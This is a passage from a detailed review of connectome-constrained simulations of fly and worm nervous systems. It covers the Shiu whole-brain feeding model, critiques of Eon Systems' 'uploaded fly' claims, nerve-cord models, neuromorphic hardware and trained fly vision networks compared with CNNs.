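For a less selective test, the researchers bred flies in which light activated one chosen cell type. They tested 106 types in the brain's feeding region and watched for the rostrum to lift. The model had predicted that activating 11 of the types would lift the rostrum, and 10 did. It had predicted no lift for the other 95, but four of them lifted it.

Some of the predictions were new. One group of taste neurons, called Ir94e after a receptor they carry, responds to low concentrations of salt, and researchers had thought it attracted flies. The model predicted that these neurons would suppress MN9, though not enough to overcome strong sugar. As predicted, activating the Ir94e neurons made real flies less likely to extend the proboscis to a weak sugar solution, but they still extended it to a strong one. Activating the bitter-sensing neurons stopped the response to both.

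The model also predicted that sugar and water share much of their route to the proboscis. At matched strengths, sugar activated 377 neurons in the model and water activated 391, with 250 in common. Shiu and colleagues silenced six neurons that the model predicted a fly needs to respond to water, and silencing five of them reduced the response. They also silenced five neurons that the model predicted were unnecessary, and this made no difference for four of them, with Usnea again the exception.

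To see how much of this came from the wiring, the researchers shuffled the connection strengths at random and activated the sugar neurons again. MN9 responded in every run with the real strengths but in only one of 100 shuffled runs. This is a weaker control than a degree-preserving rewire, but it shows that a network with the same mix of strengths wouldn't necessarily produce the response.

### Grooming

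The second circuit Shiu and colleagues chose makes a fly clean its antennae with its front legs. Neurons at the base of each antenna detect movement and excite two types of neuron in the brain, aBN1 and aBN2. These excite two types of descending neuron, aDN1 and aDN2, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Years of experiments had already worked out this circuit.

The model recovered the circuit from both its input and its output. When Shiu and colleagues activated 147 of the antennal neurons in the model, all four known cell types in the circuit responded. Among the 300 most active neurons, only four besides aDN1 could make aDN1 fire: aBN1, aDN2 and two others that had almost no effect.

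The simulation predicted aBN1's response better than synapse counts alone would have. Two groups of antennal neurons, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1 through 103 and 78 synapses respectively, but only JO-CE activated it strongly in the simulation, and recordings from living flies confirmed this. JO-F probably had less effect because it also excites three inhibitory neurons that connect to aBN1. Silencing those three in the model allowed JO-F to activate aBN1, though nobody had tried this in a fly when the paper appeared.

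Shiu and colleagues report that another group activated walking neurons and sugar neurons together in the simulation and correctly identified neurons that regulate walking.

### What the 91% and 95% count

Two accuracy figures for this model have circulated widely. Human Progress reprinted a claim by Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of Eon Systems, that it "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy", and Futurism repeated the number. The figure probably comes from the 106 cell types that Shiu and colleagues activated with light:

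| | Rostrum lifted in flies | Rostrum did not lift |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicted it would lift | 10 | 1 |
| Model predicted it would not | 4 | 91 |

The model identified 10 of the 14 cell types that lift the rostrum, with one false alarm. This is more informative than its overall accuracy of 95% (101 of the 106 cell types), because most types do not lift the rostrum and answering "no" every time would have scored 87%.

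The 91% covers all 164 predictions, including the same 106. Without those 106, Shiu and colleagues report 84% accuracy. Each prediction is a yes-or-no or more-or-less statement, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether the fly needs that neuron to feed. The model had no body, so nobody compared a simulated fly's movements with a real fly's. An accuracy of 84% on questions this specific is a good result for a network with one adjustable number, and it is the best evidence so far that wiring predicts function in a well-studied fly circuit.

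The result doesn't depend on the exact value of that number, since changing it by 30% in either direction left accuracy at 85% or 88%. The choice of signs matters more. When Shiu and colleagues treated glutamate as excitatory, bitter taste no longer suppressed feeding, and the false alarm rate in the light experiment rose from 1% to 16%.

The researchers chose two circuits that suit the model because each has known sensory neurons at one end and a clear output at the other. They expect the model to do badly where neurons constantly inhibit one another or where neuromodulators strongly affect activity. It also ignores electrical synapses, the shapes of neurons, and internal states such as hunger. Its connections never change, so it can't learn. The researchers warn against trusting the firing rates themselves and prefer to compare rates between conditions.

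### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, where Philip Shiu now works, released a video of a virtual fly that walked to food, stopped to groom and began to eat. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, the company's chief executive, Andregg (2026), called it "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". That figure matches the one for the 2024 model, which had no body, and Andregg gave no separate measurement of the virtual fly. A reporter for The Verge who had studied animal behaviour couldn't work out what the figure was supposed to mean.

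Two days after that announcement, Eon Systems explained the system in *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The brain was the 2024 model, and the body was NeuroMechFly, which Pavan Ramdya's group at EPFL in Switzerland first published in 2022. The body is modelled on an X-ray scan of a real fly, has 87 joints, and runs in a physics engine that computes forces and contact with the ground. EPFL's *Simulating how fruit flies see, smell, and navigate* describes how the second version of NeuroMechFly added virtual eyes and antennae.

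Eon connected the brain model and the virtual body in a loop that repeats every 15 ms. A stimulus in the virtual world, such as sugar under a leg or dust on an antenna, activates the matching sensory neurons. The brain model runs for 15 ms, and Eon then converts the activity of a few output neurons into commands. The neuron types DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets forward speed, the antennal descending neurons start grooming, and MN9 starts feeding. The body carries out the commands for 15 ms, which changes what the fly senses next.

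So the connectome helped determine *when* the fly walked, turned, groomed or ate, but controllers trained to imitate real flies determined how it moved its legs. In an insect, the nerve cord controls much of this movement, and FlyWire doesn't include it. Eon's staff also set by hand how strongly each stimulus drove the sensory neurons and how sharply the fly turned for a given amount of neural activity. They also fed the output of a separate vision model into the simulated brain, but described the resulting activity as somewhat "decorative" because it had little effect on the fly's behaviour.

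The sharpest criticism came from people who want brain emulation to succeed. *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes emulation research, argues that with a body like this, even a random number generator could produce what looks like behaviour. The virtual world made this even easier by presenting one task at a time, often with only one sensible thing to do. Zeleznikow-Johnston made much the same point on the forum LessWrong. He thought a short script telling the fly to groom if dusty, feed if it touched sugar and otherwise walk would have produced a very similar video.

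The Carboncopies Foundation also objects to judging an emulation by whether the fly reaches its food. It wants to know whether the model's neurons fire in the patterns of a living fly, and whether the model has the fly's internal compass and the memories of one individual, so even perfect behaviour would not meet its standard.

Eon concedes most of the factual points in its own technical post. It describes the work as an integration of published parts and says that the results don't prove that structure alone can recover a fly's whole range of behaviour. The company has conceded less about the word "upload". Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in different levels. Zeleznikow-Johnston replied that the 2024 model would then already have been a partial upload before Eon worked on it.

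Eon could have answered the script objection by shuffling the connectome and rerunning the simulation, but its post reports no such run. The earlier experiments give some reason to think that the feeding signal, at least, depends on the wiring, but the video adds no further evidence. Two weeks later, another group made a worm's connectome drive a fly's body, as The Transmitter reported in *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*.

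### Adding the nerve cord

The newer maps that include the nerve cord let modellers simulate some of what Eon had to leave to controllers. Pugliese and colleagues (2025) simulated the cord's connectome and identified a small circuit in it that generates the rhythm of walking. They also activated descending neurons one at a time in the simulation to predict what each does. The circuit helps explain how a simple command to walk becomes a repeating pattern in the legs, a step that Eon's brain model skipped. Engineers have long used rhythm-generating circuits, known as central pattern generators, to make robots walk, and NeuroMechFly's walking controller contains one. The connectome therefore helps locate the fly's version of a mechanism that roboticists already used.

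In the preprint *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (October 2026), Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues joined the brain, the nerve cord and a body in one system and ran the controls that Eon had not. They simulated 172,433 cells from the BANC map. This is more than the map's own count of neurons, partly because they kept every cell in the list of connections, including 6,404 that the map labels as something other than neurons. They used the 2024 model's equations and constants unchanged.

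Before adding a body, they tested 15 pathways whose role in the fly is already known, with criteria for success set in advance. A pathway passed if stimulating it activated the right target, if the effect vanished when the network was rewired with each neuron's number of connections preserved, and if the result matched the fly's behaviour in the way they had specified. Seven passed, including the sugar and bitter pathways and a visual pathway that triggers escape. Pathways generally worked if they supplied at least 2% of the target's input synapses and failed if they supplied 0.02%.

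Several failures had an identifiable cause. The giant fibre, a large descending neuron that triggers the escape jump, didn't activate its motor neuron because in a fly the two cells are joined mainly by an electrical synapse, which the map doesn't show. When Minnick and colleagues added a connection by hand to stand in for it, the pathway worked. Steering also went wrong. In a walking fly, DNa02 turns the body by shortening the strides on its own side. The silent network had no ongoing activity for DNa02 to reduce, so driving it made the legs on that side more active, which would turn the simulated body the wrong way.

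The sugar pathway passed but was much weaker than in the 2024 model. MN9 fired about twice a second when the sugar neurons fired 200 times a second, and not at all when they fired 100 times a second, the rate Shiu and colleagues used to set their constant. Water didn't activate MN9 at all. The BANC map captures fewer synapses for some neurons than earlier maps did, so a constant set on one map may not suit another. When Minnick and colleagues gave every neuron a little random background activity, about two inputs a second, the sugar response fell below their threshold for success. Real brains always have more background activity than the model, so this problem is more serious than the count of seven passes suggests.

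### Finding food with and without the fly's wiring

Minnick and colleagues then put the network in the NeuroMechFly body and sent 20 simulated flies through nine arenas. The flies differed only in their random inputs and starting conditions. The arenas held 32 odour sources in total, mostly behind walls.

| Condition | Sources reached, of 32 |
|---|---|
| Fly's own wiring | 30.25 (95%) |
| Degree-preserving rewire | 5.80 (18%) |
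| Mushroom body disconnected | 3.45 (11%) |
| Random walk at the same speed | 2.20 (7%) |

They also recorded the leg commands from successful runs and replayed them in a fly that started facing 30 degrees away and whose senses had no effect on its movement. It reached 2% of the sources, compared with 94% for a fly that started at the same angle with its senses working. So the flies weren't succeeding by walking a fixed path that happened to lead to the source.

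How strongly the 95% to 18% advantage over rewired controls supports spillover depends on what the wiring did in the simulation. A rule that Minnick and colleagues wrote by hand, not the network, worked out which way to turn. It compared the odour on the two sides of the head and turned the fly towards the stronger one. The connectome supplied a single number, which they call the valence, and the rule multiplied the turn by it. The valence is the activity of the mushroom body's approach-promoting output neurons minus that of its avoidance-promoting ones. With a large positive valence the fly steers towards the smell, and with a valence near zero it ignores it.

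In the rewired network hardly any activity reached the mushroom body, so the valence was close to zero and the flies wandered. Minnick and colleagues showed this in a separate arena with three sources, where a fly with its mushroom body disconnected found none of them. When they fixed its valence at a constant close to the normal value, it found all three every time. The rewired fly, given the same constant, found 2.55 on average. In this task, a constant valence could replace the whole mushroom body. The experiment shows that the fly's wiring carries a smell signal to the right place and that most rearrangements of it do not, but it doesn't show that the wiring navigates better than a simple alternative.

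Unlike the constant, the mushroom body can learn. Minnick and colleagues added a rule that weakened some of its output synapses whenever they delivered a simulated punishment. After training with an odour, the valence turned negative and none of the 20 flies approached the source. But punishment without any odour had the same effect. In the network as mapped, about two-thirds of the mushroom body's main neurons fired whatever the fly smelled, and kept firing when there was no smell. In a real fly, 5 to 10% respond to a given odour. Minnick and colleagues had to cut the strength of one class of synapse to 15% of its original value before the flies learned to avoid the odour only if it had been paired with punishment. The learning rule came from earlier experiments on flies, not from the map.

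Minnick and colleagues left the unknown values at their assumed settings, but they mention a proposed model that would instead start from the connectome and adjust it using recordings of how the brain responds when experimenters stimulate particular neurons. Such a model should predict activity better, but it would be harder to tell how much the connectome contributed. This is already hard to tell for trained controllers such as FlyGM and for the virtual fly in Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life*, whose network learned from the movements of real flies.

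### Running the fly on a chip

Shiu and colleagues needed about five minutes on one processor thread to simulate one second of activity in the 2024 model, partly because ordinary processors are poorly suited to this kind of network. Neuromorphic chips, designed to resemble networks of spiking neurons, pass a message only when a neuron fires, so they do little computation while most of the network is silent.

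Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025), in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, fitted the entire FlyWire connectome onto 12 of Intel's Loihi 2 chips. Memory was the main difficulty, because each chip limits how many connections a neuron can send or receive, and some fly neurons have thousands of partners. Wang and colleagues found ways around these limits, and the simulation ran orders of magnitude faster than on conventional hardware, with a larger advantage when activity was sparser. *FPGAFly* (2026) described putting a fly connectome of 166,700 neurons on a single reprogrammable chip.

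Running the simulation faster makes it practical to run many more controls and to keep a simulated brain in step with a robot. It doesn't make the model more accurate, since the chips run the same kind of simplified neuron. Wang and colleagues compared only two ways of running the fly's network, so the speedup doesn't show that a fly-like network is more efficient than other networks at any task AI developers care about.

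### Do these simulations contain a usable principle?

The 2024 model easily meets the requirement that a discovery depend on a connectome. Nobody could have run its simulations without FlyWire, and they led to findings that experiments confirmed. But those findings are about flies, and the nearest thing to a general principle is how the brain handles food and water. Earlier experiments had shown that hunger acts mainly on the sugar-sensing neurons and that thirst tunes the water-sensing ones. The simulations added the finding that both sets of neurons feed a largely shared pathway. In general terms, this means scaling each input by how much the system currently needs it and then combining the inputs. Artificial neural networks already weight their inputs before adding them, and Shiu and colleagues didn't test whether the fly's arrangement improves on this.

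The brain-and-cord model comes closer, because it does a task that a robot might do and does it better than a rewired control. But it doesn't beat the baseline, which is the same body with the same hand-written turning rule and a fixed valence. That baseline found every source in the arena where Minnick and colleagues tested it. Their 2% rule is useful to anyone reading a connectome, but it isn't a computation that an artificial system could use.

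Andregg lists discovering "intelligence algorithms that evolution invented" among the reasons to pursue emulation, so Eon, at least, expects emulation to reveal such algorithms, as do people who worry that the research feeds AI. Its fly isn't an example of this, because the company presented no algorithm taken from the connectome and no comparison with a simpler controller, and the fly's walking came from existing methods.

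Wang and colleagues describe their work as a step towards brain-inspired AI, and the hardware seems more likely to interest engineers than anything else covered here. But Intel had built Loihi 2 before anyone ran a fly connectome on it. The connectome was a large network that was difficult to run on the chips, and if the solutions to the memory problem spread to other uses, AI developers will have gained a better tool rather than an algorithm from the fly.

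## Fly vision models trained on a task

Shiu and colleagues gave every neuron in their whole-brain simulation the same electrical properties. That simplification doesn't suit the fly's motion-detecting circuits, where many neurons never fire spikes and detecting motion depends on some neurons responding later than others. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024) instead found values for these properties by training the network to detect motion in video. They didn't train it on recordings of real neurons, so they could test the result against those recordings.

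### The motion circuit and its map

A fly's compound eye has roughly 700 to 900 facets in a hexagonal grid. The optic lobe behind it has layers made up of columns, one for each facet. Many cell types appear once in every column and connect to their neighbours in nearly the same way throughout. Signals from the photoreceptors soon divide between an ON pathway, which responds to brightening, and an OFF pathway, which responds to dimming. The first neurons that respond to a particular direction of motion are T4 in the ON pathway and T5 in the OFF pathway. Each has four subtypes, a to d, which respond most strongly to different directions.

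Lappalainen and colleagues modelled 64 cell types across 721 columns, with 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections. Because they had no complete map of the optic lobe, they merged two partial reconstructions from Janelia, which together contained only 1,801 neurons, and used an algorithm to assign many of these to columns. They then averaged the wiring into one template and repeated it across the grid, so the model represents a standardised patch of eye rather than any one fly's.

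They also corrected some of the wiring by hand. A neuron needs inputs from different places to detect direction, and the reconstruction had missed some of the unevenness in T5's inputs from Tm9 cells. According to the supplement to *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, the modellers replaced those inputs with values from an earlier anatomical study. They took the signs of the connections mostly from separate data on which transmitter-related genes each cell type uses, and had to guess the signs for a few types.

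### The equation and its 734 unknowns

Each neuron i has a voltage V(i) that changes according to

τ dV(i)/dt = −V(i) + V_rest + e(i) + Σ s(i,j)

The time constant τ sets how slowly the voltage follows its input, and V_rest is the level it settles at without input. The term e(i) is the light signal, which is zero for every neuron except the photoreceptors. The sum adds up the inputs from all the neurons j that connect to i, and each input is

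s(i,j) = α × σ × N × f(V(j))

Here N is the number of synapses, σ is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, and α is the strength of a single synapse. The function f(V) equals V when V is positive and zero otherwise, so a neuron sends no signal when its voltage is below zero.

All neurons of one type have the same τ and V_rest, and all connections from one type to another have the same α. Ten synapses from an Mi1 neuron to a T4 neuron therefore have twice the effect of five. But five synapses from a Tm3 neuron to the same T4 neuron can be stronger or weaker than five from Mi1, because connections from Tm3 to T4 have their own α. Training sets 734 values: 65 time constants, 65 resting voltages and 604 synapse strengths. Each cell property has 65 values instead of 64 because the modellers split the giant neuron CT1 into two types of small unit.

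Lappalainen and colleagues calculated how many values they would have had to find under looser assumptions:

| Assumption added at each step | Values to find |
|---|---|
| Any neuron may connect to any other | 2,196,421,955 |
| Neurons of the same type share their properties and pattern of inputs | 3,046,355 |
| Connections reach no further than five columns | 384,605 |
| Only the pairs of cell types that connect in the map may connect | about 55,000 |
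| Strength is proportional to the number of synapses | 734 |

The biggest cut comes from assuming that the same circuit repeats across the eye. Convolutional neural networks (CNNs), long a standard network for processing images, are built on the same assumption and need no wiring map. The measured wiring accounts for most of the fall from 384,605 to 734, a factor of about 520.

### Training on an animated film

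The task was to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed of motion at each point in a picture. Lappalainen and colleagues used 23 sequences from *Sintel*, a computer-animated film that vision researchers use because the correct optic flow is known for every frame. They reduced each frame to 721 grey points, one for each column, and fed these to the simulated photoreceptors.

A small second network, the decoder, converted the activity of 34 cell types into arrows showing the direction of motion. It received activity from only one instant at a time, so it couldn't detect motion by comparing one instant with the next. The simulated neurons therefore had to compute the direction and pass it to the decoder.

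For each short clip, the training software measured the error in the arrows and traced it back through every time step to calculate how a small change in each value would affect the error. It then adjusted all the values slightly to reduce it. This is gradient descent with backpropagation through time, a standard way to train recurrent networks. The modellers also penalised resting voltages that left neurons silent. After about 250,000 rounds, the networks could estimate motion in clips they hadn't trained on.

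Different sets of values might do the task about equally well, so the modellers trained 50 networks with the same wiring. The networks ended up with different values, and the modellers concentrated on the ten with the lowest errors.

### What the trained networks predicted

Lappalainen and colleagues showed the networks the flashes, edges and bars that experimenters had shown to flies, and compared the responses with results from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to brightening or dimming. The median response across the 50 networks matched these results for all 32 types, and the best network matched them for 30. As in flies, the networks' T4 cells responded to moving bright edges and their T5 cells to moving dark edges, while the neurons that feed T4 and T5 favored no particular direction of motion.

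The networks detect direction by combining fast excitation with delayed inhibition from a neighbouring column. T4c, which prefers upward motion, receives excitation from its own column through Mi1 and Tm3, and inhibition from the column above through Mi4 and CT1. Suppose a bright edge takes 40 ms to cross from one column to the next. The excitation is +10 and arrives at once, while the inhibition is −10 and arrives 40 ms after the edge reaches the column above. Each lasts for less than 40 ms. With these made-up numbers, T4c's input is:

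| Time | Edge moving up | Edge moving down |
|---|---|---|
| 0 ms | +10, as the edge reaches T4c's own column | 0, as the edge reaches the column above |
| 40 ms | 0, as the edge reaches the column above | +10 − 10 = 0, as the edge reaches T4c's own column |
| 80 ms | −10 | 0 |

The upward-moving edge excites T4c before the inhibition can interfere. The downward-moving edge triggers the inhibition first, in time to cancel the excitation. Experimenters had already found this arrangement in living flies, and the networks developed it from the wiring and training on the task.

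To find out which parts of the model mattered, the modellers built versions without some of them. Networks with the full wiring but random values in place of trained ones still predicted the ON and OFF preferences accurately, though they did poorly on direction. The ON and OFF result therefore needed no training, which supports the view that wiring can predict function, but it did need the signs of the connections (whether each one excites or inhibits). Photoreceptors inhibit the next cells, so brightening lowers those cells' voltage, and each further inhibitory step reverses the response again. A model with the wrong signs will predict the wrong preferences, however good the wiring map is. Direction selectivity needed both the training and the cell-by-cell wiring, and getting the *preferred* direction right also needed the synapse counts.

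These are good results for a network trained without recordings. But the answers were already in the literature, so the test was less demanding than the one in which Shiu and colleagues tried the 2024 whole-brain model's new predictions on flies. The modellers chose motion detection partly because so much was known about it, and they knew which inputs to T5 to check when they corrected the map.

The networks also made predictions that went beyond the existing experiments, including that a cell type called TmY3 detects motion separately from T4 and T5. They also predicted that T4 neurons with the same preferred direction excite one another, which strengthens their response when the whole scene moves one way. Nineteen of the modelled types have the lopsided inputs that direction selectivity requires, but the networks predicted that only 12 of them are direction selective, so the method does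 more than pick out every neuron with suitable anatomy.

### Where the networks disagree or fail

The 50 networks solved the task in different ways, and some did not match the fly. Lappalainen and colleagues grouped them by the behaviour of T4c, which preferred upward motion in one group, as it does in the fly (average error 5.297), downward motion in another (5.316), and had no preference in the third (5.357). *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026) gives the error for always answering "no motion" as 5.77, so the three groups reduced that error by 8.2%, 7.9% and 7.2%. A network could therefore give T4c the opposite preference, or none, and still do the task almost as well.

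Two other cell types, Mi4 and Mi9, inhibit T4 from opposite sides. In the fly, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to dimming. The networks that reversed T4c's direction were the ones that had also swapped these preferences. Once an experimenter has measured T4c, a modeller can discard the networks with the wrong direction, and the remaining ones will also have the correct preferences for Mi4 and Mi9.

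It is harder to tell whether TmY3 has a preferred direction, because nobody had recorded from it when the paper appeared. The networks fell into four groups, and TmY3 had a preferred direction in two of them. The modellers favour the group with the lowest error, which is also the only one that gets the known preferences of all TmY3's inputs right. Across all 50 networks, those with lower errors tended to have more realistic T4 and T5 cells (r = 0.60), but low error may not be a good guide to realism. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) cites a later study by Karaneen and colleagues, who retrained the networks and found that similar task performance didn't reliably identify the ones that matched experiments.

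The networks also make errors. Their Tm4 neurons respond to a small flash in the opposite way from real Tm4 neurons. Dhawan also tested the 50 networks on an illusion in which living flies turn in response to a stationary pattern of repeated gradients from dark to light. He had predicted that at least 35 networks would signal the motion that flies appear to see. Three did for each version of the pattern, and none did for both. The training may explain this, since detecting motion in a still picture doesn't help a network measure real motion accurately, but Dhawan didn't establish that this was the cause.

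He also silenced T4 and T5 in every network. Forty of the 50 then passed his motion test on at most two of eight clips. The other ten passed on more, so they must have relied partly on other cells. In a fly, silencing T4 and T5 greatly weakens the response to the still-picture illusion, so these cells almost certainly matter to what it sees. A researcher who studied only one of the 50 networks could misunderstand how the circuit works.

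### How far wiring and a task determine the rest

Lappalainen and colleagues suspected that their method worked because most neurons in the circuit connect to few others. With fewer connections there are fewer strengths to find, and probably fewer ways to do the task. They tested this on artificial networks, where they could know every connection strength. They first trained networks to recognise handwritten digits, as stand-ins for brains. They then copied the wiring of each into a second network, trained that on the same digits, and compared corresponding neurons in the two.

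When neurons had 10% of the possible connections, the median correlation between corresponding neurons was 0.85. At 80%, it was 0.38. But if the second network also received estimates of the connection strengths, each off by up to half, the correlation stayed above 0.9 however dense the wiring was. The fly model lies between these cases because synapse counts show the relative, but not the absolute, strength of connections between the same two cell types.

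This test was favourable because the original network and its copy learned the same task in the same way, and signals in both passed in one direction only. The fly's visual system evolved rather than being trained on an animated film, and it has many loops.

*Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, 2025) develops a theory of the more general problem. A "student" network must reproduce the activity of a "teacher" network, which stands in for the brain. Both have the same wiring, but their neurons and synapses have different properties. The theory shows that the wiring is often not enough to determine the behavior of a network that performs a given task.

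For example, suppose an input of 1 reaches neurons A and B, both of which excite C, and the task requires C to respond with 2. A and B could contribute 1 each, 1.5 and 0.5, or 0.5 and 1.5, with the same wiring and output in every case. Recording A alone would also reveal B's contribution, because the two must add up to 2.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory suggests that something similar holds for much larger networks. According to the abstract of a talk at the van Vreeswijk Theoretical Neuroscience Seminar (2024), recordings from a small subset of neurons can remove the ambiguity and make the student network match the teacher, and the theory can rank which neurons to record first. The scarcity of fly recordings is therefore less of an obstacle than it looks, provided that experimenters can record from the highest-ranked neurons. The theory also explains the T4c result, in which one measurement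 was enough to settle two other cell types.

The fly's internal compass puts more demands on wiring than motion detection does. A ring of neurons tracks which way the fly is facing by sustaining a bump of activity at one point on the ring. The bump must move round by the right amount when the fly turns and stay put when the fly is still. Theorists call this a continuous attractor because activity can settle anywhere along a continuous range, and they have long known that it needs finely tuned connections. Any unevenness could make the bump drift towards some headings and away from others, and the measured wiring is noticeably uneven.

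In *From Synapses to Dynamics*, Duan, Dong and Fiete (2025) started from the raw connectome of this circuit and used machine learning to estimate unknown properties for whole cell types, without adjusting individual neurons or synapses. The resulting network held a heading and kept track of turns at a range of speeds, so the uneven wiring can support a compass with only modest tuning. As with motion, the modellers already knew what the circuit was for, and showing that wiring is compatible with a known function is easier than discovering an unknown one.

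A later study, *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026), raises doubts about what such tuning captures. It compares nine versions of the compass wiring. Four are maps of different flies, and five are variants of those maps in which researchers filtered the data, corrected the tracing or detected synapses differently. These technical differences were about as large as the differences between flies, and trained models stopped working when researchers moved them to another version without retraining. The fitted values evidently depended on details of one reconstruction, some of which may be mapping errors rather than features of the fly.

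### Matching neurons to behaviour without a map

In *Mapping model units to visual neurons reveals population code for social behaviour*, Cowley, Calhoun and colleagues (2024) tied the parts of a network to real neurons using the effects of silencing those neurons, rather than a connectome. They studied LC neurons, which carry signals from the optic lobe to the central brain, in male flies courting females. They silenced 23 types, one at a time, and recorded how the males then moved and sang.

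Their model takes in the last 300 ms or so of what the male would have seen and predicts his movement and song. It begins with an ordinary CNN and ends with a densely connected network that outputs the behaviour. The two are connected only through 23 units, one for each silenced neuron type. When the researchers trained the model on data from a male without working LC11 neurons, for example, they held the LC11 unit at zero. They call this knockout training. Each unit has to learn to do what the corresponding neurons do, or the model will mispredict the behaviour of flies that lack them.

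The researchers then recorded five of the LC types in males watching a simulated female. The matching units accounted for about 35% of the repeatable variation in the neurons' responses, although the model had been trained only on behaviour. When the researchers used some of the recordings to find the best weighted mixture of all 23 units for each neuron type, the figure rose to about 65%. The model therefore held much of the information in units other than the matching one. Knockout training still produced a closer match to the neurons than dropout, a common machine-learning technique that switches off random units during training.

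The main biological finding was that courtship depends on combinations of LC types, including some previously linked to other behaviours such as escape. Earlier work had suggested that each type detects one feature and drives one behaviour. The new finding did not require a wiring diagram, which the researchers hope to add later. Their model is less useful to anyone looking for a fly algorithm, because the CNN and the decision network at either end are not designed to copy the fly's circuits.

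### What AI has gained

Nearly everything that makes these models work came from machine learning. Lappalainen and colleagues took their training algorithm, software, film and measure of error from it, and a pruning technique from AI research produced the sparse wiring in the digit test. In an earlier paper from the same laboratory, *A Connectome Based Hexagonal Lattice Convolutional Network Model*, Tschopp, Reiser and Turaga (2018) also used a machine learning method, backpropagation through time, to train a simplified model of the first two stages of fly vision to track objects. Networks that started from the connectome's weights developed direction-selective T4 neurons, while those that started from random weights did not, a success for neuroscience that relied on methods from AI.

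Lappalainen and colleagues don't claim in their 2024 paper that the fly's wiring made the network better at estimating motion, though it could have. They trained five CNNs, each with 414,666 adjustable values, on the same task, but used them to estimate the lowest error their model could reach, not to test whether it could outperform them.

Dhawan gives error figures for a similar comparison. He trained CNNs of three sizes and tested them on the same clips as ten of the released fly networks. The smallest CNN had exactly as many trainable parameters as a fly network and its decoder combined.

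| Model | Adjustable values | Average error | Reduction from "no motion" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer "no motion" | – | 1,209.6 | – |
| Fly networks | 8,161 | 1,132.7 | 6% |
| Small CNN | 8,161 | 1,098.7 | 9% |
| Medium CNN | 50,002 | 1,040.6 | 14% |
| Large CNN | 988,418 | 1,028.8 | 15% |

Dhawan calls the comparison descriptive because he could not establish which clips the fly networks had trained on. His best reconstruction suggests that they had seen 11 of the 16 test clips, while the CNNs had seen none. That should have helped the fly networks, but they still did worse. The test doesn't isolate the effect of the wiring, since the two kinds of network also differ in their decoders, their training schedules and how they retain past input. Still, an engineer who wanted to estimate motion with about 8,000 adjustable values would have done better with a CNN than with a fly network.

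The fly networks did look more robust. Dhawan searched for the smallest change to a moving pattern that would make a network report the wrong direction. At the two contrasts where he tested all the CNNs, the fly networks withstood changes about twice as large as the small CNNs did. But the medium and large CNNs came much closer to the fly networks, and at the two lowest contrasts the large ones slightly surpassed them, though he tested only two large CNNs there. A network can evidently get most of this robustness without a fly's wiring.

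The networks detect direction by exciting a detector from one place and inhibiting it, after a delay, from the place next to it. This method is easy to describe without mentioning a fly, but the idea of delayed inhibition is older than the fly connectome. Horace Barlow and William Levick proposed in 1965 that it makes cells in the rabbit's retina selective for direction, and Bernhard Hassenstein and Werner Reichardt had proposed a different delay-based detector for insects in 1956. Both ideas came from experiments on animals, long before anyone had a fly connectome. The connectome and the model helped identify which cells carry out the computation in a fly.

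The model's makers released the code and all 50 trained networks, so lack of access can't explain why engineers haven't made more use of it. Most of the uses published in 2026 study the model itself. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) examines how it responds to adversarial changes and a visual illusion. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* compares the fly's wiring with rearranged versions, as does *Structure alone supports efficient visual computation in the Drosophila visual system* (2026), which uses a different model.

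*The (Butter)fly Dream* (2026) applies the fly model to video from world models, which are AI systems that predict how a scene will unfold. It keeps the 50 networks fixed, shows them the clips, and tests whether a simple classifier can separate the clips by the activity they produce in the simulated neurons. The experiment also includes an untrained network with the same wiring, which can show whether the training matters. The fly model is used here to examine an AI system's output and contributes nothing to how the world model works.

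The closest thing to an engineering product is FlyVision, from *From the Drosophila Visual Connectome to General-Purpose Computer Vision* (2026). It is an image-processing network with a reusable core based on the fly's visual wiring and separate input and output stages for each task. Its developers have applied it to chest X-rays and to estimating the age of brains. Its design draws on the connectome, not on the trained motion model. To show whether the fly's wiring helps, FlyVision would have to be compared with both an ordinary network of the same size and a rewired control.

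## Worm simulations from OpenWorm to BAAIWorm

Lappalainen and colleagues could train their model of fly vision because they knew what the circuit was for. A worm uses the same 302 neurons to find food, escape from touch, lay eggs and do much else, so a modeller can't recover the missing values by training a model on one task. Modellers have had the worm's wiring since 1986 and have built many partial simulations from it, but no whole-brain simulation that the field accepts.

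A 2025 assessment of these efforts in the magazine Asterisk set the standard that a simulated worm on a simulated plate should behave like a real worm on a real plate. It should react the same way when poked or exposed to light, and its errors shouldn't build up over time. The author, who is working on a worm simulation, judged that the problem was still open and that the main obstacle had been a lack of data on living neurons.

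### What the worm's map leaves open

Most worm neurons don't fire all-or-nothing spikes like the neurons in Shiu and colleagues' fly model. Their signals are graded, which means that the amount of transmitter they release rises and falls smoothly with their voltage. A common way to model the current that neuron j sends into neuron i through a graded synapse is

I = g × S(V(j)) × (E − V(i))

V is a neuron's voltage and g is the strength of the connection. S rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the sending neuron's voltage increases, and E is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the receiving neuron. If neuron i is at −40 mV, a synapse with an E of 0 mV excites it and one with an E of −70 mV inhibits it. An electron microscope image shows the synapse and its size, but not g, E or the shape of S.

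Gene activity gives clues to whether a connection excites or inhibits, because it shows which transmitters a cell can make and which receptors its partner has. But these clues can mislead: the neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with glutamate, yet in a living worm it excites AIY because it also releases neuropeptides.

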